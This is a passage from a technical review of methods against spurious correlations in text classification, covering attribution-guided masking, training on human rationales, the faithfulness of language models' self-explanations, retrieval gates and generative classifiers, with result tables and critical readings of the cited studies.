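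Distinguishing spurious words from genuine ones requires additional information. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) trains a separate classifier to do this, using examples that people have labelled. Removing the words most likely to be spurious improved worst-case accuracy.

AGM could still help as a general regulariser. In a two-class task, the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The squared penalty is therefore proportional to (1 − p)², so with everything else equal it is 2,500 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. It acts mostly on texts that the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, whether or not they contain spurious words.

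The paper describes the pooled vector as the final vector of RoBERTa's summary token. If the classifier used only that vector, the gradient at every other position would be zero, and so would every other token's score. But the published heat maps show scores for individual words, so the code presumably pools the vectors differently.

### What the penalty achieved

Harkare and colleagues trained on three of four domains (film reviews, Amazon product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets) and tested on the fourth, using eight random seeds. Their main measure is the absolute difference between F1 on the training domains and F1 on the held-out domain, so smaller is better. The table compares four versions of AGM, with standard deviations for tweets.

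| Version | Films | Amazon | Hotels | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and contrastive loss | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.244 ± 0.015 |
| Penalty only | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.244 ± 0.023 |
| Contrastive loss only, random tokens | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.260 ± 0.028 |
| Both losses, random tokens | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.261 ± 0.020 |

The four versions had similar results on the three kinds of review. From the tweet results, Harkare and colleagues conclude that attribution provides a meaningful signal that random selection cannot replace. The averages favor attribution, but the evidence is weak. When both losses were used, choosing tokens by attribution instead of at random reduced the gap by 0.017, with a standard error of about 0.009. The reduction would have to be about 0.019 to be significant in an ordinary t-test.

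Four other methods that also trained on three domains had gaps of 0.238 to 0.264 on tweets. Harkare and colleagues acknowledge that AGM is not statistically distinguishable from the best of them. One of the four, Fish, trains the model so that the gradients from different domains point in similar directions.

The main comparison also includes plain BERT and RoBERTa, but their scores are averages over models trained on one domain each. The paper doesn't report results for a plain RoBERTa trained on three domains, which is the baseline needed to show that AGM helps. Its appendix gives the F1 of each single-domain model, which allows a rougher check.

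| Held-out domain | Plain RoBERTa, average of single sources | Plain RoBERTa, best single source | Fish, three sources | AGM with both losses, three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.826 | 0.909 (Amazon) | 0.906 | 0.903 |
| Amazon | 0.900 | 0.938 (films) | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Hotels | 0.872 | 0.905 (Amazon) | 0.892 | 0.881 |
| Tweets | 0.681 | 0.710 (Amazon) | 0.707 | 0.706 |

AGM beats the average of the single-source models but not the best one, even though it had three times as much training data. Choosing the best source after seeing the results favours plain RoBERTa, and most of these differences are small. Still, the table gives no evidence that AGM does better than ordinary training on a well-chosen source. Plain BERT trained only on Amazon reviews reached 0.720 on tweets, higher than any method trained on three domains.

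The gap between scores on training and unseen domains can be misleading, because a method can reduce it by doing worse on its training domains. A higher score on the unseen domain also counts as a gap. When Amazon was held out, AGM scored 0.935 on the unseen reviews and 0.914 on its training domains, which was counted as a gap of 0.021.

Harkare and colleagues also show that AGM spreads attribution more evenly over the words of a tweet, with less on usernames and slang. In one example, the prediction also changed from wrong to right. The penalty directly rewards more even attribution, so the heat maps confirm that training worked as designed, but not that the model relies on better words. AGM makes training two to three times slower.

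### A failed predictor

AGM grew out of an attempt to predict which transfers would fail. Harkare and colleagues defined attribution drift as

drift = 1 − cos(average attributions on source data, average attributions on target data)

If a model relies on words specific to its domain, its attributions should change in a new domain, and a larger change should go with a larger gap. Across 12 pairs of domains, the correlation between change and gap was 0.21 when each domain had its own model, 0.007 when one model processed both domains, and 0.04 when the single-model comparison included only words found in both.

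Their explanation is that words shared between domains are mostly general sentiment words such as "great" and "terrible", whose attributions hardly change. Comparing only shared words excludes the domain-specific words that might cause the gap. With only 12 pairs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the result does not support AGM's premise that reliance on domain-specific words causes the gap.

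### Changing representations instead of tokens

Some methods keep the tokens and change the vectors that the model computes from them. NFL, from *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, limits how much fine-tuning can change a pretrained model. In the "book" and "movie" experiment from the opening section, its best version raised accuracy on reviews without the planted association from 53.3% to 92.9%, but the study doesn't report worst-group accuracy. CCR, from Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, drops final-layer features one at a time to estimate which ones the label depends on, and gives more weight to examples that the first model got wrong. PRIFT, from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification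 Using Latent Space Geometry*, starts from a written description of the suspected shortcut, such as a text in Hemingway's style. It turns the description into a direction in the model's vector space and removes most of the variation between texts along that direction. The table below gives worst-group accuracy, which MASKER, DBR and AGM don't report. PRIFT has the highest score on three of the four datasets, but it uses a different encoder from the BERT model behind the other two columns, which may explain part of its lead. It also needs someone who can describe the shortcut. Its gain on CivilComments is 16.7 points in the paper's results, not the "over 20%" in the abstract. Zhou and Zhu ran each CCR experiment only once, so CCR's smaller gains are uncertain.

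| Dataset | Suspected shortcut | Plain BERT | CCR | PRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Mentions of identity groups | 57.4 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| MNLI | Negation words | 67.9 | 75.2 | 79.6 |
| Yelp, rewritten | Hemingway's or Shakespeare's style | 85.0 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Beer palate | Added comments on look or smell | 90.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |

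## Does training on human rationales help?

Masking methods rely on guesses about which words are spurious, but people can mark the words that justify a label. Training on these marks reliably makes a model's highlights more like a person's, but its effect on accuracy is usually small and varies with the model and task. The closest study of sentiment classifiers found that the gains on unfamiliar data did not come from greater reliance on the marked words.

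### Three ways to use the marks

The most direct way is to train the selector on them. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, replace the usual length penalty with a cross-entropy term:

loss = prediction loss − (λ/l) Σ [eₜ log pₜ + (1 − eₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

Here l is the number of tokens, eₜ is 1 if annotators marked token t and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the selector's probability of keeping token t. The term is small when the selector keeps the marked tokens and drops the others.

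A classifier can read the full text and learn to identify the human rationale as a side task. Chen and colleagues added a layer that predicts whether each sentence or token belongs to the rationale. This layer shares a BERT encoder with the classifier, so training it also changes the vectors that the classifier uses.

The third way, explanation regularisation, adds a loss that pulls the model's attention or attribution scores towards the marked tokens. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, use this loss for one attention head:

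loss = classification loss + λ Σ (aₜ − dₜ)², with dₜ = eₜ / Σ eₖ

The attention weight aₜ is the share of attention that BERT's summary token gives to token t. Dividing by the number of marked tokens makes the targets dₜ sum to one, as attention weights do. Suppose an annotator marks only "excellent" in "The performances were excellent", so the target is (0, 0, 0, 1). If the attention weights are (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2), the squared differences add up to 1.02. Shifting attention from "performances" to "excellent", to give weights of (0.05, 0.1, 0.05, 0.8), lowers the sum to 0.055 and so reduces the loss.

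Other versions measure the distance differently. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens) uses binary cross-entropy between the marks and the attention weights in the last layer. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and chooses λ from nine values between 0.001 and 10. None of these designs needs marks at test time.

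### Early gains

Stacey and colleagues trained BERT on the 550,000 sentence pairs of e-SNLI and applied the loss to three attention heads in the last layer. Average accuracy over 25 seeds rose from 89.8% to 90.2% on ordinary test data and from 79.4% to 80.2% on a harder subset. It also rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points on MNLI, which the model had not been trained on, but did not improve on ANLI, a set that people wrote to fool classifiers. When they shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence, accuracy fell below that of plain BERT on both e-SNLI and MNLI, so the gains depended on which words people had chosen.

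Carton and colleagues had less success with the simplest way of training a selector. The table gives accuracy on three tasks.

| Dataset | Full-text BERT | Selector without marks | Selector trained on marks | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Plain supervision beat full-text BERT only on FEVER. The last column shows the best of 72 configurations for MultiRC and FEVER and the best of 36 for e-SNLI, where the gain was not statistically significant. The best configuration on each dataset tagged words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones. The predictor could still read the whole text, so these models can't guarantee that a prediction didn't depend on words tagged as unimportant.

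### Fourteen tasks and four models

Kamp and colleagues tested the attention loss much more widely, on six datasets and four models of 110 to 160 million parameters, with three seeds each. Two of the models, BERT and ModernBERT, process text in both directions, while the other two, Pythia and GPT-Neo, process it from left to right.

Some of the datasets yield several tasks. In one, the classifier decides whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage, and the test sentences come either from the training topics or from new ones. Eight of the 14 tasks reuse older grammatical annotations. For example, the classifier may have to decide whether a sentence names a person, with the name as the rationale.

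The table gives the F1 score with the attention loss divided by the score without it, so 1.14 is a 14% improvement. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Task | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, same topics | 1.01* | 0.93* | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Arguments, new topics | 1.14* | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| HateXplain, union of marks | 1.01 | 1.07* | 1.22* | 1.02 |
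| HateXplain, intersection of marks | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.14* | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98* | 0.99* |
| Adverb phrases | 1.00 | 0.98* | 0.95* | 1.02 |
| Adjective phrases | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Subordinate clauses | 1.01* | 1.03* | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Particles | 1.03* | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Names of people | 1.01* | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Names of organisations | 0.99* | 1.01 | 1.00* | 1.00 |
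| Names of places | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Other names | 1.00 | 1.03* | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Average performance rose in six tasks for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. The interval lies entirely above 1 for 11 of the 56 combinations of task and model, and entirely below 1 for six. Kamp and colleagues advise caution in interpreting intervals based on three runs.

The most encouraging result is BERT's on new topics, where its F1 rose from 69 to about 79 with the attention loss. That is only three points below its score on familiar topics, where the attention loss hardly helped. The other three models did slightly worse on new topics with the attention loss than without it. BERT may have benefited more because, without the attention loss, its F1 was 12 points lower on new topics than on familiar ones, while the other models each dropped by about three points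 or less.

The largest ratio, 1.22 for ModernBERT on hate speech, was measured against a low starting score. The model rose from 49.9 to about 61, still below the 66.0 that plain BERT scored without any marks. Kamp and colleagues mostly used default training settings, so some of this gain may have made up for poor tuning.

Stacey and colleagues found a gain of less than half a percent. The flat e-SNLI result for BERT is consistent with that, since its interval over three seeds runs from a loss of 0.5% to a gain of 1.2%.

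### Why sufficiency did not predict the gains

Kamp and colleagues expected human rationales to help most when they had good sufficiency, meaning that the marked words supported the label on their own. For BERT, the correlation across datasets was in the expected direction (−0.49), but with only six datasets it was far from significant. The other models showed weak correlations or none. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a separate classifier could learn to find the marked words.

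Within a dataset, the pattern was the reverse of what they expected. They compared accuracy on the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where the marked words did worst on their own, with accuracy on the tenth with the lowest. On new-topic arguments, BERT with the attention loss was 62 percentage points more accurate on the high-scoring texts. The difference was 75 points for GPT-Neo on the task where it gained most, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

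They conclude that sufficiency mainly measures the influence of the surrounding words, and they rename it "contextual impact". Suppose the marked words alone give the correct label a probability of 0.80 in two reviews. In one, the surrounding words raise it to 0.95, for a sufficiency of 0.15. In the other, they lower it to 0.50, for a sufficiency of −0.30. The marked words are equally informative in both reviews, so the difference in sufficiency comes from the surrounding words.

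Part of the pattern follows from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses that of the predicted label. In a two-class task, a score can exceed 0.5 only if the full text gives the correct label a probability above 0.5, which means the ordinary classifier is right. If the score is below −0.5, the classifier is wrong. The results on the argument task show exactly these thresholds. This supports Kamp and colleagues' warning against treating sufficiency as a measure of how useful a rationale will be in training, but makes the correlation with correct predictions less surprising.

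### Does the model come to rely on the marked words?

An attention loss can make a classifier's attention match human rationales without changing which tokens the classifier uses. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this by training a model with one attribution method and examining it with others. They trained a version of RoBERTa for long texts on SST-2, with 15 random seeds, and tested it on four other sets of reviews.

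They guided the model with top-layer attention, with attention rollout (which combines attention from all layers) or with the input multiplied by its gradient. In ordinary joint training, they added the explanation loss to the classification loss. In constrained training, they minimised the classification loss while requiring the explanation loss to stay close to the lowest value it could reach:

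minimise classification loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

The table shows how well two attribution methods ranked the marked words above the others on SST-2, where a score of 50 is chance. DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through every layer, was not used in training. The last column is the average F1 over Movie Reviews, Yelp, IMDB and Amazon film and television reviews.

| Training | Top-layer attention | DecompX | F1 on SST-2 | F1 on other datasets |
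|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 44.6 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, top-layer attention | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 63.9 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

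Joint training on top-layer attention more than doubled the agreement between attention and the human marks, but the DecompX score barely changed. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss. By the top layer, the vector at "excellent" can already contain information from "performances", so attention can move to "excellent" while the prediction still depends on "performances". In their layer-by-layer analysis, agreement rose only in the top layer, which supports this explanation.

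The same training raised average F1 on the other datasets by 0.9 points, so the gain probably came from something other than reliance on the marked words. Much of the gain came from avoiding a few bad runs. On Movie Reviews, the average rose from 91.0 to 93.1 and the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4. In ordinary t-tests on the published averages, only the 0.7-point gain on Yelp would be significant.

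Constrained training with rollout made the model depend more on the marked words, according to every attribution method tested, but F1 fell on both SST-2 and the other datasets. The gap between SST-2 and the other datasets shrank from 4.2 to 3.0 points only because F1 fell more on SST-2.

The constraint is severe, so a milder increase in reliance might still help. The study covers only one model and one task, and its SST-2 marks come from applying a rule to people's phrase ratings, not from asking annotators to justify a label. Even so, it is strong evidence that better-looking attention doesn't explain better accuracy on new data. Neither in-domain accuracy nor agreement with human marks predicted which runs would transfer best.

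Recent work on hate speech fits this pattern. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) supervised one of BERT's 144 attention heads. The overlap between its highlights and human spans rose from 0.02 to 0.54, while classification F1 stayed about the same. Deletion tests gave mixed support for the abstract's claim that the explanations are more faithful. Compared with plain BERT's attention, sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, but comprehensiveness worsened from 0.447 to 0.417.

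### What annotators leave out, dispute or find convincing

Human marks can also be poor training targets because they may be incomplete. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, found that few projects ask annotators to mark everything relevant. One project told annotators to mark enough to give "convincing support" and not to go out of their way to mark everything. If someone marks "excellent" in a review and stops before reaching "moving", the attention loss trains the model to ignore "moving".

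Carton and colleagues measured how much such omissions matter. On MultiRC, a BERT model trained on full texts scored 68% on full texts and 74% on the human rationales alone. Randomly removing about 40% of the marked tokens eliminated the advantage, while adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. So their better selectors gave extra weight to keeping marked words.

Even a careful human rationale can mislead a classifier. The published MultiRC figures imply that showing the model only the rationale corrected about 13% of its predictions and made about 7% wrong. In one FEVER example, the claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator didn't mark the statement that it belongs to the Wanda Group, which shows the claim is false. Carton and colleagues tried ignoring the rationales that led to wrong predictions, but this didn't improve accuracy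 on any of the three datasets.

Annotators also disagree about which words to mark. HateXplain has three annotators per post, and their agreement is 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Disagreeing Rationales* gives the example of a post attacking people who support immigration, which two annotators called hate speech and one called offensive. The table shows what remains when their marks are combined in different ways.

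| Rule | Words kept |
|---|---|
| Union (anyone marked it) | illegal, immigration, islamic, culture, refugees, idiot, liberal, progressives, globalists |
| Majority | illegal, immigration, islamic, liberal, progressives, globalists |
| Intersection (everyone marked it) | immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists |

The intersection drops "idiot", the one plain insult, and keeps words that mostly name the post's targets. Those words help a person explain why the post is hateful, but they also appear in harmless posts. A model could learn to treat them as evidence of hate, which is the kind of shortcut that the tests on CivilComments revealed.

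Kamp and colleagues found larger gains with the union than with the intersection and conclude that disputed words are worth including. But the gains are reported as ratios to the baseline, and the union's ratios are larger because its baselines were lower. Both versions contain the same texts and labels, and the baseline never uses the rationales, yet ModernBERT's baseline was 49.9 with the union and 54.7 with the intersection. Multiplying each baseline by its ratio gives final scores of about 61 with the union and 62 with the intersection. For Pythia they are about 62 and 64, and for BERT and GPT-Neo they are practically equal.

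*Disagreeing Rationales* compares taking the union of annotators' marks with taking a majority vote, using a single seed. With Eilertsen and colleagues' method, the union lowered F1 on the majority label from 68.2 to 66.2, but raised the score for matching the spread of annotators' labels from 63.4 to 68.5. A method that first trains the model to predict hidden marks did worse with the union on both measures. The best way to combine marks may depend on whether the classifier should predict the majority label or the spread of labels.

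People may also mark words that would persuade someone else. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite systematic differences between demographic groups in which words they mark, so there may be no single human rationale to copy. In e-SNLI, the marking instructions varied with the label, and Carton and colleagues suspect that the pattern of marks reveals the label as a result. Models trained on human rationales were almost always right when given only the marked words, but new texts come without these marks.

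### What the marks cost

For tasks such as sentiment or topic classification, asking annotators to highlight their reasons at most doubles the time per text, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues, and the extra time falls with practice. If the time does double, a project could label two texts in the time it takes to label and highlight one. Highlighting is then worthwhile only if it improves the model more than another labelled text would.

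Some studies in their survey claim much larger gains, equating one document with a rationale to as many as 20 without, or one explanation to 100 labels. Such gains are most plausible when labelled texts are scarce. Stacey and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations helped more with fewer training examples. BERT improved a lot on new topics with 4,000 training sentences, but only a little on e-SNLI with 550,000 training pairs. But Kamp and colleagues and Ferreira and colleagues compare models trained on the same texts with and without marks, so their results don't show whether spending the money on more labels would have worked better. Marks can also make a selector less robust, as they did in Chen and colleagues' inserted-sentence tests.

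Marks can be collected with less human work. *ER-Test* (2022) describes word lists that annotators write once for a whole task. *REFER* (2023) matched human marks about as well with half of the annotations as with all of them, and its task accuracy fell as the share of marked texts grew. For each of two tasks, *Learning to Explain* (2026) had people mark 30 examples, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark the training texts. Human annotators still marked the test sets.

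Collecting rationales can be worthwhile even if no model trains on them. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that annotators make fewer labelling mistakes when they have to justify their choices, and that the rationales can reveal ambiguous instructions.

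## Do large language models make learned token selection unnecessary?

Most of the methods described so far train a small network on thousands of labelled texts. Without a trained selector, a large language model can classify a review from a written instruction alone and then list the words that supposedly decided the answer. The listed words usually look sensible, but the model has processed the whole text before it lists them, so other words may also have affected the answer.

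### Asking a model for its words

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, used two prompts. They first gave the model a film review and asked whether it was negative or positive overall. They then asked it to list individual words from the review that showed evidence for its answer, up to a set limit. Without a limit, the models returned about 80% of the words in SST sentences, where people had marked about 30%, so Brandl and Eberle set the limit to the number of words people had marked in each sentence.

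The model computes the label and the list separately. It first turns the review into a probability for each possible label. It then processes the review, its own answer and the new instruction, and generates words that are likely to follow. The list therefore may not contain the words that determined the label. A model that labelled "The performances were excellent" positive because of "performances" could still list "excellent", since people usually cite such words when they explain a positive review. Asking for the list before the label doesn't solve this, because the full review is still in the prompt and the model can use words it didn't list.

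*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation may change its decision. It also notes that the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, so a single run isn't enough to tell whether an explanation is faithful.

### Early tests of quoted words

On English film reviews, three of the four models Brandl and Eberle tested listed words that agreed moderately well with the words people marked, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60. The fourth, Mixtral, reached 0.32 to 0.35. Agreement was lower on news articles about forced labour, at 0.24 to 0.44 for signs of physical and sexual violence and 0.06 to 0.16 for the vaguer category of abuse of vulnerability. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, showed almost no agreement with people on either task.

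Masking the words the model listed lowered the probability of the correct label about as much as masking the words chosen by people or by the attribution method, so Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are similarly faithful. However, the attribution method was a weak baseline because it often gave its highest scores to words in the instruction instead of the review.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They masked the important words and counted how often the predicted label changed. At first, this test was useless on e-SNLI, the sentence-pair task, because some of the models gave nearly every pair the same label. Masking every word changed none of the predictions of Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on the task and repeated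 the test. The table gives the percentage of e-SNLI predictions that changed.

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Highest input times gradient | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| All | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

For two of the three models, the listed words mattered less than random ones. Part of the reason may be that the models sometimes failed to follow the instruction and listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask. Fine-tuning may also have made their lists worse, since Llama-3's agreement with human marks on e-SNLI fell from 43.1 to 30.0. On the other two datasets, the listed words mattered more than random words for all three models, but the best attribution method always did better.

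A low rate of changed predictions doesn't always mean the list is bad. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two versions of Tulu-2, a model built on Llama 2, for the single most important word in a text. On tweets, hiding that word changed the predicted sentiment in about 13% of cases. Doi and colleagues then hid each word in turn and picked the one whose absence lowered the predicted label's probability most. Hiding even that word changed the prediction in only 30% to 34% of cases, because most tweets contain other evidence. The models' own choices therefore changed the prediction roughly 40% as often as the words found by this search.

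Training the models to name the words found by this search raised the share of named words that changed the prediction. On new tweets, that share rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger one. It also rose in three of the four comparisons on other tasks. Extra training on the correct class labels had little or no such effect on tweets, so the gain came from training on the explanations.

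### Tests on newer models

All of those models are now old and small. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They measured how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to altered versions of a question. Explanations improved these predictions by 11% to 37% on a normalised scale. A model's explanations of its own answers helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about their own decision rules. But 5% to 15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading.

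The study covered explanations in general, not lists of quoted words. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) comes closer, because it has models edit a text so that their own prediction changes. Larger models succeeded more often (the correlation between size and success was 0.87), and their edits matched human rationales better. The edits stayed small, so the larger models weren't succeeding by rewriting the whole text.

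Other recent work trains models to explain themselves more faithfully. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a word or phrase into a prompt and rewards the model for mentioning the insertion only if it changed the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own answers. The models improved even on a type of test absent from their training data.

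These results are good reasons to take a current model's explanation more seriously than one from Llama 2. But they measure average reliability over many prompts, whereas a select-then-predict model with a hard mask can guarantee, for each text, which words the predictor did not receive.

### Trained selectors against Llama 3.1

Liu and colleagues compared their small recurrent selectors with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on beer and hotel reviews. They tested the language model with two worked examples in the prompt and, separately, with fine-tuning on the class labels. The table gives overlap F1 with human rationales. The selector is FR with A2I, the attack-based correction described earlier.

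| Aspect | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | Selector, 10% of text | Selector, 20% of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer look | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 | 82.7 |
| Beer smell | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 71.2 |
| Beer palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 | 53.7 |
| Hotel location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 | – |
| Hotel service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 | – |
| Hotel cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 | – |

The selector did better on beer and on hotel location, while Llama did better on the other two hotel aspects. The selector had an advantage because its target lengths were close to the share of text that people had marked (18.5% for beer look), whereas Llama chose its own length. For beer look, 86.3% of the words that the fine-tuned Llama quoted were in the human rationale, but it quoted only 46.2% of the words people had marked.

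Some of Llama's failures had little to do with finding evidence. In one example, it was asked to judge a beer's look but judged the whole beer, quoting praise for its taste and aftertaste. The comparison shows that a tiny network trained for one task could match an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. Current models are far larger and much better at following instructions, so we can't conclude from this that trained selectors would beat them.

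### Gates on retrieved text

Learned gates have reappeared in systems built on language models. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine finds passages related to a question, and the language model uses them to write its answer. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but also adds more irrelevant text.

Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, keep the passages out of the prompt. A separate encoder turns each retrieved token into a vector cⱼ, and a gate gives the token a weight between 0 and 1:

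γⱼ = sigmoid(w · [cⱼ; h] + a)

Here h is the language model's internal vector at the last position of its input, and [cⱼ; h] is the two vectors joined end to end. Leaving out the dropout used in training, the method then adds the weighted tokens to h:

new h = h + α · LN(Σ μⱼ γⱼ cⱼ)

LN is layer normalisation, α is a learned strength, and μⱼ is a learned weight for position j that is the same for every question. The language model stays fixed. Training adds a penalty on the average gate, similar to the sparsity penalties on earlier soft gates.

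The question has little influence on the gate, although the paper describes the gate as conditioned on it. The product w · [cⱼ; h] is the sum of a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on h. The question therefore raises or lowers all the gates together and can't change which of two tokens has the higher gate. Suppose the token parts are 1 and −1. If the question part is 0, the gates are 0.73 and 0.27. If it is −3, they are 0.12 and 0.02, in the same order. Layer normalisation then cancels any scaling that all the tokens share, so the model can't detect from low gates alone that every passage is useless. The gate mostly learns which tokens tend to be useful in general, so relevance to the question has to come from the search engine.

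The next table gives average F1 on four question-answering datasets. Putting passages in the prompt needs no training, so the fairest comparison is with the version of ReFilter trained on general data.

| Language model | No passages | Passages in the prompt | ReFilter, general training | ReFilter, trained on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.9 | 26.0 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.0 | 30.3 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
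| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.3 | 18.7 | 21.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.3 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 37.1 |

With general training, ReFilter improved two of the models by about three points and did not improve the other two. Averaged over five sets of biomedical questions, it scored 1.0 to 2.8 points higher than putting the passages in the prompt for all four models.

To test robustness, Chen and colleagues replaced 33% or 66% of the retrieved text with irrelevant passages from medical Wikipedia articles. ReFilter's scores fell less than those of the other methods, although the paper shows this only in a plot. Shuffling the passages also lowered its scores less than those of ordinary retrieval. However, medical text is easy to distinguish from material about general questions, and the ReFilter experiments include no misleading passages. In the 2022 tests of select-then-predict models, misleading sentences did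 a lot of harm, while random Wikipedia sentences did little.

The gate also explains only part of the gain. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing it lowered the average score from 25.2 to 24.4, but improved the score on two of the four datasets. Removing the "token mask", which seems to be the position weights μⱼ, lowered the average to 22.2.

### Scoring the text instead of the label

Generative classifiers are a different answer to spurious words, with no selection at all. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given the text. A generative one estimates the probability of the text given each label and picks the label that makes the text most likely. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, do this with a small language model by putting a special label token before each training text. To classify a new text, they run the model once per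 label and compare

log p(x | y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens, y)

Suppose "lackluster" is eight times as likely after the negative label as after the positive one, and the next word, "performances", is three times as likely after the positive label. If both labels are equally common, the odds are 8 to 3 in favour of negative, a probability of 0.73. The spurious word "performances" still affects the result, but it can't replace the evidence from "lackluster".

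Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier stops learning once a spurious word lets it fit most of the training data, while a generative one must keep modelling every word. Their results on CivilComments, their only text dataset, support this. For comments where the shortcut worked, the ordinary model's gradient soon vanished, but the generative model's did not.

The generative model reached 61.4% accuracy on the worst-performing group, against 53.3% for ordinary training, but its average accuracy was only 79.8%, against 90.6%. Most comments in the dataset are harmless, so always answering "not toxic" would score almost 89%, more than the generative model's average. An ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments reached 58.1% on the worst group and still averaged 90.1%.

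Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite pattern on the same dataset. Like Li and colleagues, they also tested models that put the label after the text, so the model learns to generate the text but predicts the label in a single pass. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, for models of similar size (42 million parameters in the earlier study and 30 million in the later).

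| Design | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label only | 91.4 / 35.7 | 91.7 / 43.3 |
| Label after the text | 91.7 / 35.4 | 91.6 / 52.9 |
| Label before the text (generative) | 79.8 / 61.4 | 89.7 / 27.1 |

One possible reason is that the studies chose their final models differently. Li and colleagues used accuracy averaged equally over the two classes, which favours models that label more comments toxic. Kasa and colleagues used a score weighted by class size, which favours the non-toxic majority, and ran their text experiments with a single random seed. The smallest generative model scored 0% on its worst group, but its other scores exactly match those of a model that always answers "not toxic", so the 0% shows a failure to learn rather than reliance on a shortcut.

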